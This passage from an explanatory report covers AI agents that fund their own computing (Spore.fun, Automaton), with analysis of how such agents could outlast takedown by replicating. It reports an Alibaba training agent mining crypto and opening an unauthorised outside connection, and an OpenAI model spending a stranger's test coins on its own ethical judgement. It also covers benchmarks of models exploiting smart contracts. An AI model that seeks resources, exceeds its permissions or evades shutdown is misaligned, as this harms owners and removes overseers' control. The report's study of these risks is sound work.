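Lobstar Wilde's payment would have been the hardest for a bank to undo. Banks can often reverse a transfer to the wrong recipient, as Marino and Juels note, but the agent paid the person it meant to pay and got only the amount wrong. Pash had also allowed it to make gifts. A bank might have held the payment for review because it was so much larger than the earlier ones. Once the money had gone, the bank would probably have needed the recipient's consent or a court order to get it back.

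Many legal systems let people recover money they paid by mistake, so Pash might have had a claim. A court would then have had to decide whether the man owed Pash the tokens' nominal value of 450,000 dollars or the 40,000 dollars he got for them.

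## Spore.fun and Automaton, agents that must pay for their own computing

An agent runs only as long as somebody pays for its computer and its language model. Usually a person or firm pays, and can stop the agent by closing an account. Some developers have tried to remove this control by building agents that earn money and spend it on their own computing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a program that fully succeeds at this a self-sovereign agent, defined as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts online without continuing human involvement.

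They accept that no full example exists yet, but think one is possible in the near term. Two projects have already tried parts of the idea on the open internet. Spore.fun launched in late 2024, and its agents raised money from memecoin buyers. Automaton was released in February 2026, and its agents were supposed to find paid work.

### Agents that breed when their coin rises

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computing in secure enclaves, opened Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how each agent, a language-model program built with the ElizaOS toolkit, pays for its own computing. When it starts, the agent launches a memecoin through Pump.fun, sets up an X account and advertises the coin there. It then pays rent for its enclave with the money the coin brings in.

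An agent may reproduce if its coin's fully diluted valuation (the price multiplied by all the tokens that can ever exist) reaches 500,000 dollars. The software copies the agent's "genome", a file of settings, changes some of the settings at random, such as how often the agent posts, and starts offspring with their own wallets and coins. An agent that doesn't reach the required valuation by a deadline, such as 14 days, shuts itself down permanently, and any money left goes to a common treasury.

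That target is easier to reach than it sounds, because buyers need to put in much less than 500,000 dollars. A coin with a billion tokens is valued at that amount once somebody pays a twentieth of a cent for one of them. The coin doesn't have to be useful either, so an agent could earn the right to breed just because buyers found its coin funny.

Humans had a say in how Spore.fun's agents were bred from the start, although the project's stated principle was that only AI may create AI. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that people who held a parent agent's tokens voted on the character and purpose of its two children.

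### Thirteen descendants

Hu and Rong study artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce features of living things in software. Programs that evolve in closed simulations tend to stop producing new behaviour after a while, and they wanted to know whether evolving on the real internet would prevent this. Between January and April 2025 they collected 17,214 posts by the original Spore.fun agent, 94% of them replies. They also traced the agents' launches and payments on the Solana blockchain and held two one-hour interviews with the developers.

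The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six members, the fourth four and the fifth one. The average number of children per agent therefore fell from three for Adam and Eve to two thirds for the third generation and a quarter for the fourth. A family dies out if this average stays below one. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen descendants had stopped, and only the original was still running, with a coin valued at 1.1 million dollars and about 114,000 dollars in its wallet. Hu and Rong conclude that the experiment did not achieve the endless novelty they were looking for.

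Human traders and their bots did much of the damage. The wallets that paid for new launches were public, so "snipers" could see when a child was coming and buy its cheapest tokens in the same block as the launch. This left little for ordinary buyers and deprived the new agent of money. The developers first spread the funds over seven candidate coins and kept the one that snipers had bought least, but this also hurt honest buyers of the other six. Their next version launched coins in random phases and published an address only when the early trading looked natural.

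People wrote these defences, which Hu and Rong call crucial for the survival of later generations. Hu and Rong also admit that each rescue made the experiment a weaker test of whether agents can survive without human help.

The agents also stored every message they received, and pranksters found that if they repeated an insult often enough, an agent would start using it. Adam and Eve had identical code but responded differently when, after about two weeks, a developer proposed adding "community DNA", meaning traits suggested by people, to their offspring. Adam's account rejected human involvement, while Eve's welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the different conversations in the two agents' memories and say it doesn't reflect any real intent. The memory explanation is hard to confirm from one pair, because language models' answers vary by chance. To test it, researchers would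 have to ask many copies the same question, some with shared memories and some without.

### A program that stops at zero

Speculators funded Spore.fun's agents. On 17 February 2026 a developer named Sigil Wen announced Automaton, a program meant to support itself through honest work. The project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, promotes it as the first AI that can earn its own existence.

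A user installs Automaton and gives the agent a name and an opening instruction. The agent creates an Ethereum wallet, then repeats a cycle of choosing an action, taking it and looking at the result. It can rent servers and pay to use language models through Conway Cloud, a service by the same developer that accepts stablecoins and requires no human account. When its balance runs low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. In the next stage, "critical", it does as little computing as possible and looks for any source of revenue. It stops running when the balance reaches zero.

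An agent that does well can rent another server, put money in a new wallet and start a child agent with its own instructions. It can also rewrite its own code while running, but it is not supposed to alter its "constitution" of three laws, which every child inherits. The first law forbids harm and overrides everything else, including survival. The second requires the agent to support itself through work that others willingly pay for. The third forbids deception but lets the agent withhold its reasoning and strategy from strangers.

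A person still has to supply the first dollars, and the program includes a command that lets the creator add more.

### What became of the automatons

Two days after the announcement, Wen said in an interview that thousands of automatons were running (summarised in TBPN Digest, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0*, 2026). He said he was loading server credits 1,000 dollars at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. It isn't clear how much of this money the agents paid back. Wen counted automatons by their requests for software updates, which show that a program is running but not that it is earning anything.

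He was vague about which ways of making money worked, arguing that an agent with a profitable strategy wouldn't advertise it, any more than a human trader would. That is a fair reason to expect the public record to lean towards failures, but his vagueness also makes his claim of success impossible to check.

The accounts that users have published are discouraging. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, vmxd retells a user's report of a 14-day run. The article doesn't name the project, but the description closely matches Automaton. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on its language model and earned nothing. It wrote sales proposals that nobody had asked for (one goal was "Create live proposal batch #265") and lists of prospects that it never turned into customers. vmxd praises the engineering but points out that a wallet only lets an agent spend, and that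 the program had no way to solve the harder problem of finding buyers.

Another agent, Fortune Cat, ran on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis presents the agent's own account, which lists four "revenue models that actually work" but gives no amount for any of them. Fortune Cat had about $7.61 of credit left and ended the article by asking for tips. It had also started 371 short-lived worker agents, all of which had stopped.

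Similar experiments outside Conway Cloud went little better. *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, by agenthustler, reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet made its first $6.74 after 41 days and more than 200 runs. *The Graveyard*, by build or die, lists 66 agents from another project in which agents stop when their deposit runs out. Users ended some of them early, and the page lists only stopped agents, so readers can't tell from it what share survived.

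### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues break self-sovereignty into four properties: working without supervision, getting and spending resources, surviving the loss of any one machine, and adapting when conditions change. They arrange these into levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks on accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | End the program or withdraw its access |
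| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds money and earns enough to cover its costs | Shut down the host or account it depends on, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts copies on other machines that carry on if one is lost | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and adopts changes to its own methods and code | No single party can do it |

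Automaton is hard to place on this ladder. Its software can copy and modify itself, which are functions from the third and fourth levels, but the agents in the published accounts never reached the second level because they did not cover their costs. The original Spore.fun agent may have reached the second level for a while. Qu and colleagues still describe Spore.fun's agents as limited because memecoins were their only source of income. They also count Truth Terminal as a partial example, which is generous because people managed its money.

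### Fifty dollars in 79 days

The second level has a precise condition. Over some period, such as a week, the agent's expected revenue must be at least equal to its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

R is revenue, and E[R] is the average revenue to expect, since income varies. Inference means running the language model. The other costs are for outside tools and services, servers and storage, payment fees, and computing wasted on failed attempts.

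The best-documented test of whether an agent can pay for its own computing comes from Sami, an agent that publishes its accounts. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, gives a budget of 30 dollars a day, most or all of it for inference. The 50 dollars came from a single job in the second week, building a bot for a client. Revenue averaged 63 cents a day, or 2.1% of costs. To break even, Sami would have needed 48 such jobs, about one every 40 hours.

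The total is probably an estimate, since it equals exactly 79 days at 30 dollars a day. On day 58, samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You* put the daily budget at 15 dollars. The total cost was closer to 1,500 dollars if the budget doubled after that, and about 1,185 if it never doubled. Even on the lowest figure, the agent covered only 4.2% of its costs.

Sami's main problem was reaching customers. The blogging site dev.to banned its account after about a month of steady posting, and Zenn, a Japanese site, suspended another. Neither site gave a reason, but they may have taken the posts for spam. One marketplace for AI agents rejected every bid Sami made, and it got no work from a second. Within 40 days, all five of its sales channels had failed.

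Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a much more cheerful account. Relying on one thread on X, it reports that Japanese researchers gave six agents 600 dollars each, that five ran out of money, and that Sami supported itself. Sami's own figures contradict this. The 600 dollars plus the 50 it earned would have lasted 43 days at 15 dollars a day, or 21 days at 30. If Sami was still running on day 79, somebody else must have been adding money.

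Meeting the condition would not guarantee survival either. Suppose an agent costs 30 dollars a day and has a one-in-ten chance each day of landing a 300-dollar job. Its expected revenue equals its cost. But if it starts with 300 dollars, there is a 35% chance that it will land no job in the first ten days and run out of money. An agent with irregular income needs a surplus and a reserve, or a person willing to lend it money.

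### How much paid work AI can do now

Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index as evidence that agents are still poor at earning. The index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, including 3D design, architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

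The 2.5% figure that Qu and colleagues use was the best score when the index came out in October 2025, but it is now badly out of date. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, compared with 8.3% for the company's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Newer models have probably raised the top score further.

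The change matters a good deal for the first condition. According to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, the median project is worth 200 dollars and takes a professional about eleven and a half hours. If an agent attempts one such project a day and clients pay only for professional-quality work, it can expect to earn five dollars a day at a success rate of 2.5% and about 32 dollars at 16.1%. The higher amount would just cover a budget like Sami's.

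This rough calculation is probably too favourable to the agent. The projects that AI completes may be the lower-paid ones, and a strong model could easily use more than 30 dollars of inference on a large project. Agents in the index also don't have to find their own work. A freelancer who failed five out of six clients would soon struggle to find more, and Sami barely found any. For an agent working alone, finding customers may now be a bigger obstacle than doing the work.

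Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything, and could support itself from one profitable niche or work only when there is money to be made. They mention a developer's report on LinkedIn of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. They also cite a model whose maker puts its running cost at about a dollar an hour, or 168 dollars a week. An agent with that income and cost would have made a small profit. The income might not last, since websites quickly shut out Sami, which wrote far fewer articles.

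### Copies started and copies taken down

An agent on one server is easy to stop even if it is rich. The third level therefore requires new working copies to start at a higher rate than somebody takes copies down. Qu and colleagues write this condition as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).

Suppose 100 copies of an agent are running. If new copies equal to 25% of the current number start each day, while hosts and others remove 20%, the population grows by 5% a day, reaching 432 after 30 days and about 8,000 after 90. If the two rates are swapped, it shrinks by 5% a day, to 21 after 30 days and one after 90. Defenders could therefore succeed by consistently removing copies slightly faster than new ones start, without having to find every copy at once.

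A small population can die out even when copies start faster than they stop. If copies start and stop independently at those rates, a family that begins with one copy has an 80% chance of eventually dying out (20 divided by 25), because the first copy may well stop before it has been replaced. Starting with ten copies lowers the chance to about 11%.

The losses are unlikely to be independent, because one decision by a hosting firm or model provider could remove hundreds of copies on the same day. In that case, the average daily rate would be a poor guide to actual losses.

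Each copy also has to pay for its own computing. If each cost 30 dollars a day and earned what Sami earned, 432 copies would spend about 13,000 dollars a day and take in about 270. Copying an agent that loses money multiplies the loss, and copies that compete for the same customers may each earn less. A copy that can't pay stops running without anyone having to shut it down. Fortune Cat's 371 workers suggest that starting copies is easier than earning enough to keep them running.

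Who profits from the copies affects how well people can control them. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Each copy may keep all its earnings, all copies may share one wallet with the developer, or each may keep a private wallet and pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the second and third to appear first, because developers want to make money. Those two are also easier to police. A developer who controls a shared wallet can empty it so that the copies can't pay for computing, and investigators can trace regular payments to a developer.

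### What an agent still needs from other people

Allen and colleagues warn about "unstoppable autonomous agents" but don't claim that such agents exist yet. They call for research into which threats from combining AI and crypto are realistic and what would work against them. The agents described so far depended on several outside parties, some easier to replace than others.

Hu and Rong describe marketplaces where an agent can rent computing from many independent owners and move between them, which would make it hard for any one owner to shut the agent down. But Spore.fun's agents ran on Phala's network, and the team behind that network had a kill switch for every agent. Automaton's documentation directs agents to Conway Cloud. In each project, one organisation could probably have stopped most of the agents within hours.

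The agents also depend on a language model. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports Vitalik Buterin's point that Automaton's supposedly sovereign agents rely on models from highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies can refuse to serve an agent, but they may not know which requests come from one if it buys access through a reseller that takes crypto. An agent could instead use an open model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. The company that made the model would then have no control over the agent's access, but the agent would still have to pay for the hardware. Conway Cloud offered at least one open model, Kimi K2.5.

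Allen and colleagues note that users of a secure enclave have to trust the chip maker to have built the device as promised and kept no copy of its secret key, and that attackers may still find a way in. An agent without an enclave depends instead on the honesty of whoever runs its machine.

An agent also needs income, and an enclave can't stop its customers from losing interest or websites from blocking it. Spore.fun's agents had to find buyers for their coins on X, which limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, requires a phone number for developer access and bans accounts it considers inauthentic.

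Qu and colleagues answer that central control affects how common such agents become but cannot prevent them entirely, since an agent may spread across providers and countries. That seems right in principle, but it understates the difficulty. The agent needs a host, a model and an income at the same time, and must replace any it loses before its money runs out. None of the agents in the published accounts came close to managing this.

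They also argue that a few such agents could do great harm even if most failed, and compare them to early malware and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The comparison shows a gap in the first condition, because botnets run on their victims' machines and their operators don't pay for the computing. An agent that stole computing would have much lower costs to cover, so the evidence that honest agents can't cover theirs is less reassuring than it looks.

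Qu and colleagues prefer to act on the agents' surroundings rather than regulate the agents themselves. They suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing, making fully automated participation more expensive, and checking for a human in sensitive settings. If an agent causes harm, they want courts to be able to freeze or seize its funds, and the people who enabled or profited from it to remain liable.

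### An agent that is running out of money

Safety researchers worry more about Automaton's "critical" stage than about the rest of its design. COAI Research's *Position* argues that an agent that must find revenue or stop running has a strong incentive to bend its rules, and that it could easily interpret words such as "harm" and "genuine value" in its own favour. The laws also depend on software to protect them, and the agent can rewrite much of that software. COAI Research wants outside monitoring, human approval of irreversible actions, limits on an agent's resources and a kill switch that someone other than the agent's creator can use.

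Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to increase revenue may drift into spam or fraud because these pay better. They think good training would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

The published accounts show no sign of anything so dramatic. As their balances fell, the agents wrote proposals, articles and appeals for tips, and they probably did nothing worse than annoy some website owners. This is weak evidence of safety, because the sample is tiny and few owners would post an account of their agent's frauds. The agents may also have been too incompetent to do harm, and COAI Research itself thinks current versions probably can't do anything serious. Because the agents were told to earn money, their efforts to get it are no evidence of whether models seek resources when nobody has asked them to.

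### The case for building them in public

Wen's main defence is that somebody will build such agents anyway, and that building them where a community can watch is safer than building them in secret. He also thinks today's models are already intelligent enough and that the obstacle is permission, because websites and payment systems assume a human user. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) quotes a different defence from the software executive Nader Dabit, who argued that crypto has always advanced through people releasing odd things before anyone understood why they mattered.

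Automaton's openness has allowed some outside scrutiny. The 14-day run that earned nothing became public because a user posted the figures in the project's own repository, and critics could quote the three laws because anyone can read them. But the published code doesn't show what each running copy does. Automaton gives an agent's creator the right to audit it, the third law lets the agent hide its strategy from everyone else, and Wen expects successful agents to keep quiet. Anyone can also copy the code and delete the constitution from their copy.

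Buterin objected to the goal as well as the method, so his criticism applies even to an automaton that obeys the law and pays its bills. He said that lengthening the distance between humans and AI is not good for the world, and that Ethereum exists to free people, not to free something else while people's situation stays the same or gets worse.

COAI Research argues that market pressure, which forces an agent living on voluntary payments to serve its customers or run out of money, benefits people only while those customers are human. Agents that sell mostly to other agents can prosper without doing people any good. The argument draws on a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, which argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labour, and may stop doing so as that need fades. Nothing in the automatons' earnings suggests that this is close, but the success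 rate on freelance work rose more than sixfold in about eight months, so the possibility shouldn't be dismissed.

Christopher takes a middle position, favouring more such experiments but in controlled settings. Researchers could give agents play money and test whether they keep to the first law as the balance runs down. Researchers would learn much less about whether agents can support themselves, because that depends on customers with real money to spend.

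## Uninstructed crypto mining at Alibaba and tests of whether models can obtain money

The self-funding agents looked for money because their developers had told them to. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that an agent mined cryptocurrency during its training although nobody had asked it to. Mining means running long calculations for a blockchain to earn new coins. It doesn't require customers, which the self-funding agents rarely found, but it uses a lot of computing power, and the agent used Alibaba's computers.

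### Alerts from the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on its model ROME, describes the incident. The team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME to do programming work. In this training, the model gets a task and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it writes and runs code. Automated tests check the result, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely.

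Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like crypto mining. The team first suspected a badly configured server or a break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the relevant steps itself. Without being instructed to, it had mined crypto on graphics processors meant for training and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

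The logs make a break-in unlikely, but they don't quite rule out that the agent installed software without recognising that it contained a miner. The team's account also leaves out how much the agent mined, which coin it was and whose address received it. The address would be especially useful to know, because an agent that had made its own wallet would look much more like one seeking money than an agent that had copied a stranger's address from an online guide.

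The team concluded that current models are markedly underdeveloped in safety, security and controllability. It searched all its logs for similar behaviour and then built new training data. Some of the data consists of ordinary tasks with a hidden temptation, such as a code-editing job that the agent could finish faster by changing protected system files. The team added example solutions that avoid the shortcut, for use in later training.

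### A goal, a habit or an accident of training

The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting an agent use tools while training it by reward. This phrase combines two explanations, because "instrumental" implies that the agent was collecting resources for some purpose, while a side effect may have had no purpose.

The outside connection gives the first explanation some support, since a program trying to become independent of its owners would want both money and a way out. But the coins were no help with a programming task graded by automated tests, so for the first explanation to hold, the agent would have needed a goal that outlasted the task. The team mentions no reasoning by the model about money or what it might buy.

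Training by reward could have produced the behaviour without any such goal. Suppose an agent runs twenty commands, one of which starts a miner, and its code then passes the tests. Training may make all twenty commands slightly more likely, including the mining command, even though it didn't help the code pass. The team warns elsewhere in the paper that faulty tests can reward flawed work. This could explain why the mining recurred, but not why the agent first tried it.

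Imitation could explain the first attempt. The team trained ROME on about a million public code repositories and on tasks adapted from terminal sessions that people had posted in developer forums. Mining programs and instructions for them are common in public code, so a model with command-line access to powerful graphics processors may start mining just because people often do so on such machines.

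Imitation followed by accidental reinforcement seems the simplest explanation, though the published evidence is inconclusive. The team could test it by blocking mining. If the agent then turned to another way of getting money, it would be much more plausible that money was its goal, because an agent repeating a habit would have no reason to switch. The result would also affect the choice of remedy, since examples of good behaviour may well break a habit, but an agent pursuing money might learn only to avoid the methods the examples cover.

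### Why money helps with almost any goal

The first explanation rests on a theory called instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named. It holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for nearly everything. An agent meant to cure a disease needs laboratory time, and one meant to win at chess needs fast processors. Money buys both, and an agent can also save it for needs it has not yet foreseen. An agent may therefore seek money even if it doesn't value money for its own sake.

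It does require the money to be worth the risk. Suppose an agent would reach its goal with probability p₀ using what it already has, and with probability p₁ if it had more money. Trying to get the money carries a risk q that somebody notices and shuts the agent down. Getting money first is then worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × p₁ > p₀

If money would raise an agent's chance of success from 60% to 80%, trying to get it is worthwhile as long as the risk of being shut down is below 25%. Any risk makes trying a mistake if money would not help. Good monitoring can therefore make it unwise for an agent to seek money even when money would be useful, at least if the agent weighs the risk correctly.

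In a related result from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in a broad class of simplified decision problems, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps many options open. But the theorem concerns agents that choose perfectly, and a language model in the middle of training is far from doing so.

A later incident at OpenAI fits the theory better than the one at Alibaba. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026), OpenAI asked an internal research model in June 2026 to update a crypto trading application. The model needed to put a contract on one of Ethereum's test networks, where the coins have no value, but it had no coins to pay the fee. After failing to get free ones, it spent coins from a stranger's wallet. OpenAI discovered this three months later.

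The model had considered whether this was ethical and concluded that it was, because the coins were worthless and effectively abandoned. OpenAI commented that the model had substituted its own judgement about harm for the owner's permission. The model couldn't finish the job without the money, so p₀ in the formula was close to zero, and almost any chance of getting the fee was worth taking if finishing the task was all that counted. An ordinary assignment with a missing budget was enough to produce the behaviour, without any long-term ambition.

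Even together, the two incidents are weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because it is a claim about agents with many different goals. To test it, researchers would need to give agents a wide range of tasks, with money useful in only some of them, and count how often the agents sought it. But the Alibaba case does show that developers can't assume an agent won't seek money just because nobody has mentioned it. The team also learned of the mining from a firewall, not from its training measurements.

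### From opening a wallet to renting a server

Whether a model would seek money is a separate question from whether it could get any. Early tests of whether it could were modest. In 2023 the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became the independent organisation METR, gave simple agents twelve tasks that a program might need to do to survive on its own. One was to set up a Bitcoin wallet, which is easy and doesn't provide any money. The agents managed only the easiest of the twelve tasks.

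The UK's AI Security Institute published a much larger set of tests, RepliBench, in 2025. It divides the ability to spread without human help into obtaining resources, copying a model's files, starting copies on new computers and keeping them running. Researchers tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The scores measure task completion, not money earned.

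The models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. The institute concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of spreading by themselves but were improving quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Simulated thefts from flawed contracts

An agent can steal from a flawed smart contract without finding customers or passing an identity check. Researchers can test this ability without hurting anyone. Because a contract's code and balance are public, they can copy a blockchain as it stood on a past date, let a model attack the copy and add up how much it would have stolen.

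In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to find the flaw in a contract and write a program that profits from it. Given eight attempts at each contract, ten models together exploited 207 of them (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

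People have discussed many of these robberies online, so the models may have learned some answers in training. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 and took $3.7 million. About $3.5 million of that came from a single contract, so the success rate is a steadier measure of skill than the total. They also found that the size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complicated its code was.

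They then tried 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The search with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which would have left a tiny profit of $218. Revenue was therefore 106% of the cost of running the model, compared with about 2% for Sami, the agent that looked for honest work. The simulation gave the agents one advantage, since each started with a million coins of ether or BNB (the currency of BNB Smart Chain), far more than most thieves could get.

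Newer models do much better. For *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers assembled 12 contracts from robberies reported after the start of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release, exploited all 12 and took 35 million dollars in simulation, about 15 million more than the next-best model. Since Opus 4.5, the simulated takings of Anthropic's leading models have doubled roughly every three weeks.

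That trend can't last long. At the same rate, 35 million dollars would grow to 100 billion in about eight months, and OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the total held in smart contracts at somewhat over 100 billion. Also, once a model has broken every contract in the test, it can improve only by taking more from each one.

### Why the tests disagree

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, separately tests how well models find, fix and exploit flaws from 40 audits of contract code. In the exploitation test, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 71.0% of the flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. According to Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench*, the best models managed less than 20% when work on the benchmark began. However, the exploitation test had only 24 flaws at launch, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a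 line in the sand for onchain security*.

A few weeks later, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reported a very different result in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They tried five combinations of model and software on each of 22 robberies that had happened after every tested model's release, so no model could have seen the answers. None of the 110 attempts produced a working theft, although the agent that was best at finding flaws identified 65% of them.

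Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger test, *CyberChainBench*, which drew on 541 past robberies and used 200 of them to test exploitation. GPT-5.5 took 57.4 million simulated dollars. On average it got 43.7% of what the real attacker had taken, counting any haul larger than the attacker's as 100%.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much help the agents had.

| Test | What the agent was given | Best result | Simulated money | Cost per run |
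|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, contracts robbed after training | Code, balances, a million coins and eight attempts | Opus 4.5: 13 of 20 | $3.7 million | Not given |
| SCONE-bench, contracts with no known flaw | The same, but one attempt | GPT-5: two flaws in 2,849 contracts | $3,694 | $1.22 |
| EVMbench | Code, on an otherwise empty test blockchain | GPT-5.3-Codex: 71.0% | Not given | Not given |
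| Peng and colleagues | A copy of the real blockchain, but no hints | None of 110 attempts | None | Not given |
| SCONE-bench, updated in May 2026 | Eight attempts | Mythos Preview: 12 of 12 | $35 million | Not given |
| CyberChainBench | The type of flaw and where it was | GPT-5.5: 43.7% of the real takings | $57.4 million | $2.39 |

In the test by Peng and colleagues, agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain any tokens they needed by themselves, as a real thief would. The result is therefore a good reason not to read 71% as the chance that an agent can rob a contract in use. But it dates from early March 2026. Mythos Preview got a perfect score two months later, and although it had more help, that score makes it risky to assume that the remaining steps are still much of an obstacle.

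The smart-contract scores also predate the newest models. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 21 of 41 flaws in May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for a model OpenAI has released since then. Browsers and contracts are different targets, but a model that is much better at attacking one is probably also better at attacking the other.

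Price is unlikely to deter attackers either. In Huang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4 Pro took 44.7 million dollars and cost 37 cents a case to run, less than a sixth of what GPT-5.5 cost. DeepSeek is a Chinese company known for its open models, which it can't stop thieves from using.

### Whether defenders have gained as much

Xiao and colleagues argue that agents able to exploit contracts can also help repair them, and that developers should start using them for defence now. A developer spends less than an attacker because he has to check only his own contract, at $1.22 a run, while GPT-5's search of other people's contracts cost $1,738 for each flaw it found. He can also check his contract before anyone has put money in. A clean result doesn't prove that a contract is safe, since the best agent that Peng and colleagues tried on EVMbench found only 47.5% of the known flaws. They recommend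 using agents for a first check, followed by human auditors.

It also matters whether finding a flaw or exploiting it is harder, because a developer who finds one can start on a repair, while a thief still has to turn it into a working theft. EVMbench concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle for agents, while Peng and colleagues found that exploiting them was. If Peng and colleagues were right, defenders had an advantage in March, since agents could point out many flaws that they couldn't yet exploit. The later results suggest that this advantage has been shrinking.

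Once a contract is in use, attackers usually have an advantage over defenders. Developers publish their code so that users can check it, and *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that attackers can run their own agents on it continuously and discard every failed attempt. Owners may also be unable to fix a flaw. Only 153 of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues collected were designed to let the owner replace the code. Some owners of the other 72% could perhaps still have paused the contract or warned users to withdraw.

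Agents are also worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the best scores in EVMbench were 41.5% for fixing flaws and 45.6% for finding them. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5's corrections stopped the original attack in 47.9% of cases, but about half of these corrections also blocked legitimate users, so only 23.4% of cases counted as repairs. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the exploitation scores, because the agents worked on different sets of flaws and with different information.

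The weakness may be particular to contracts. In ordinary software, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of the flaws it was shown and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Companies can also update ordinary software after release, but most of the contracts in CyberChainBench did not allow updates.

The two flaws that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 discovered show that protecting the money can depend on reaching someone who can act. The developers of one contract never answered the researchers' messages, but an anonymous volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the other contract's developer. Four days after the agents discovered that contract's flaw, a real attacker found it independently and stole about $1,000.

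Honest researchers are using AI to look for flaws. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes the effect on platforms that pay people to report them. Reports to Immunefi rose 136% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and HackenProof received about 6,100 a month in the third quarter. Some reports identify real flaws, but many are duplicates or wrong, and security teams now use AI to sort them. The developers of Firedancer, a program for running the Solana network, made researchers destroy one SOL for each report they wanted considered for a reward.

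This evidence suggests that AI has so far helped attackers more than developers with contracts already in use, but that developers have the better opportunity with new ones. Nobody has a reliable count of the thefts that AI has made possible or prevented. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* says only that AI-assisted attacks are beginning to emerge outside the laboratory.

Some of the largest thefts don't depend on flawed contracts. Tech Trenches' *The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes* reports that the thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 got in through employees' computers. They also took over an internal AI tool and used it to reach more machines, but every published account of the break-in can be explained without a new AI capability. Mike Blank of the blockchain company R3, whom Ng quotes, expects the number of hacks to rise sharply in 2027. He thinks the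 important difference will be whether one stolen key can empty a system or only pause its operations.

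## Manfred and the Delaware proposal, companies run by AI agents

An AI agent with a wallet can pay for things, but it can't sign a lease, open a bank account or sue a customer who refuses to pay, because the law recognises people and companies, but not AI agents, as legal persons. In 2026 two American businesses had agents set up companies, and officials in Delaware drafted a law that would let an agent manage one. How much independence this gives an agent depends mostly on which person or firm stands behind the company.

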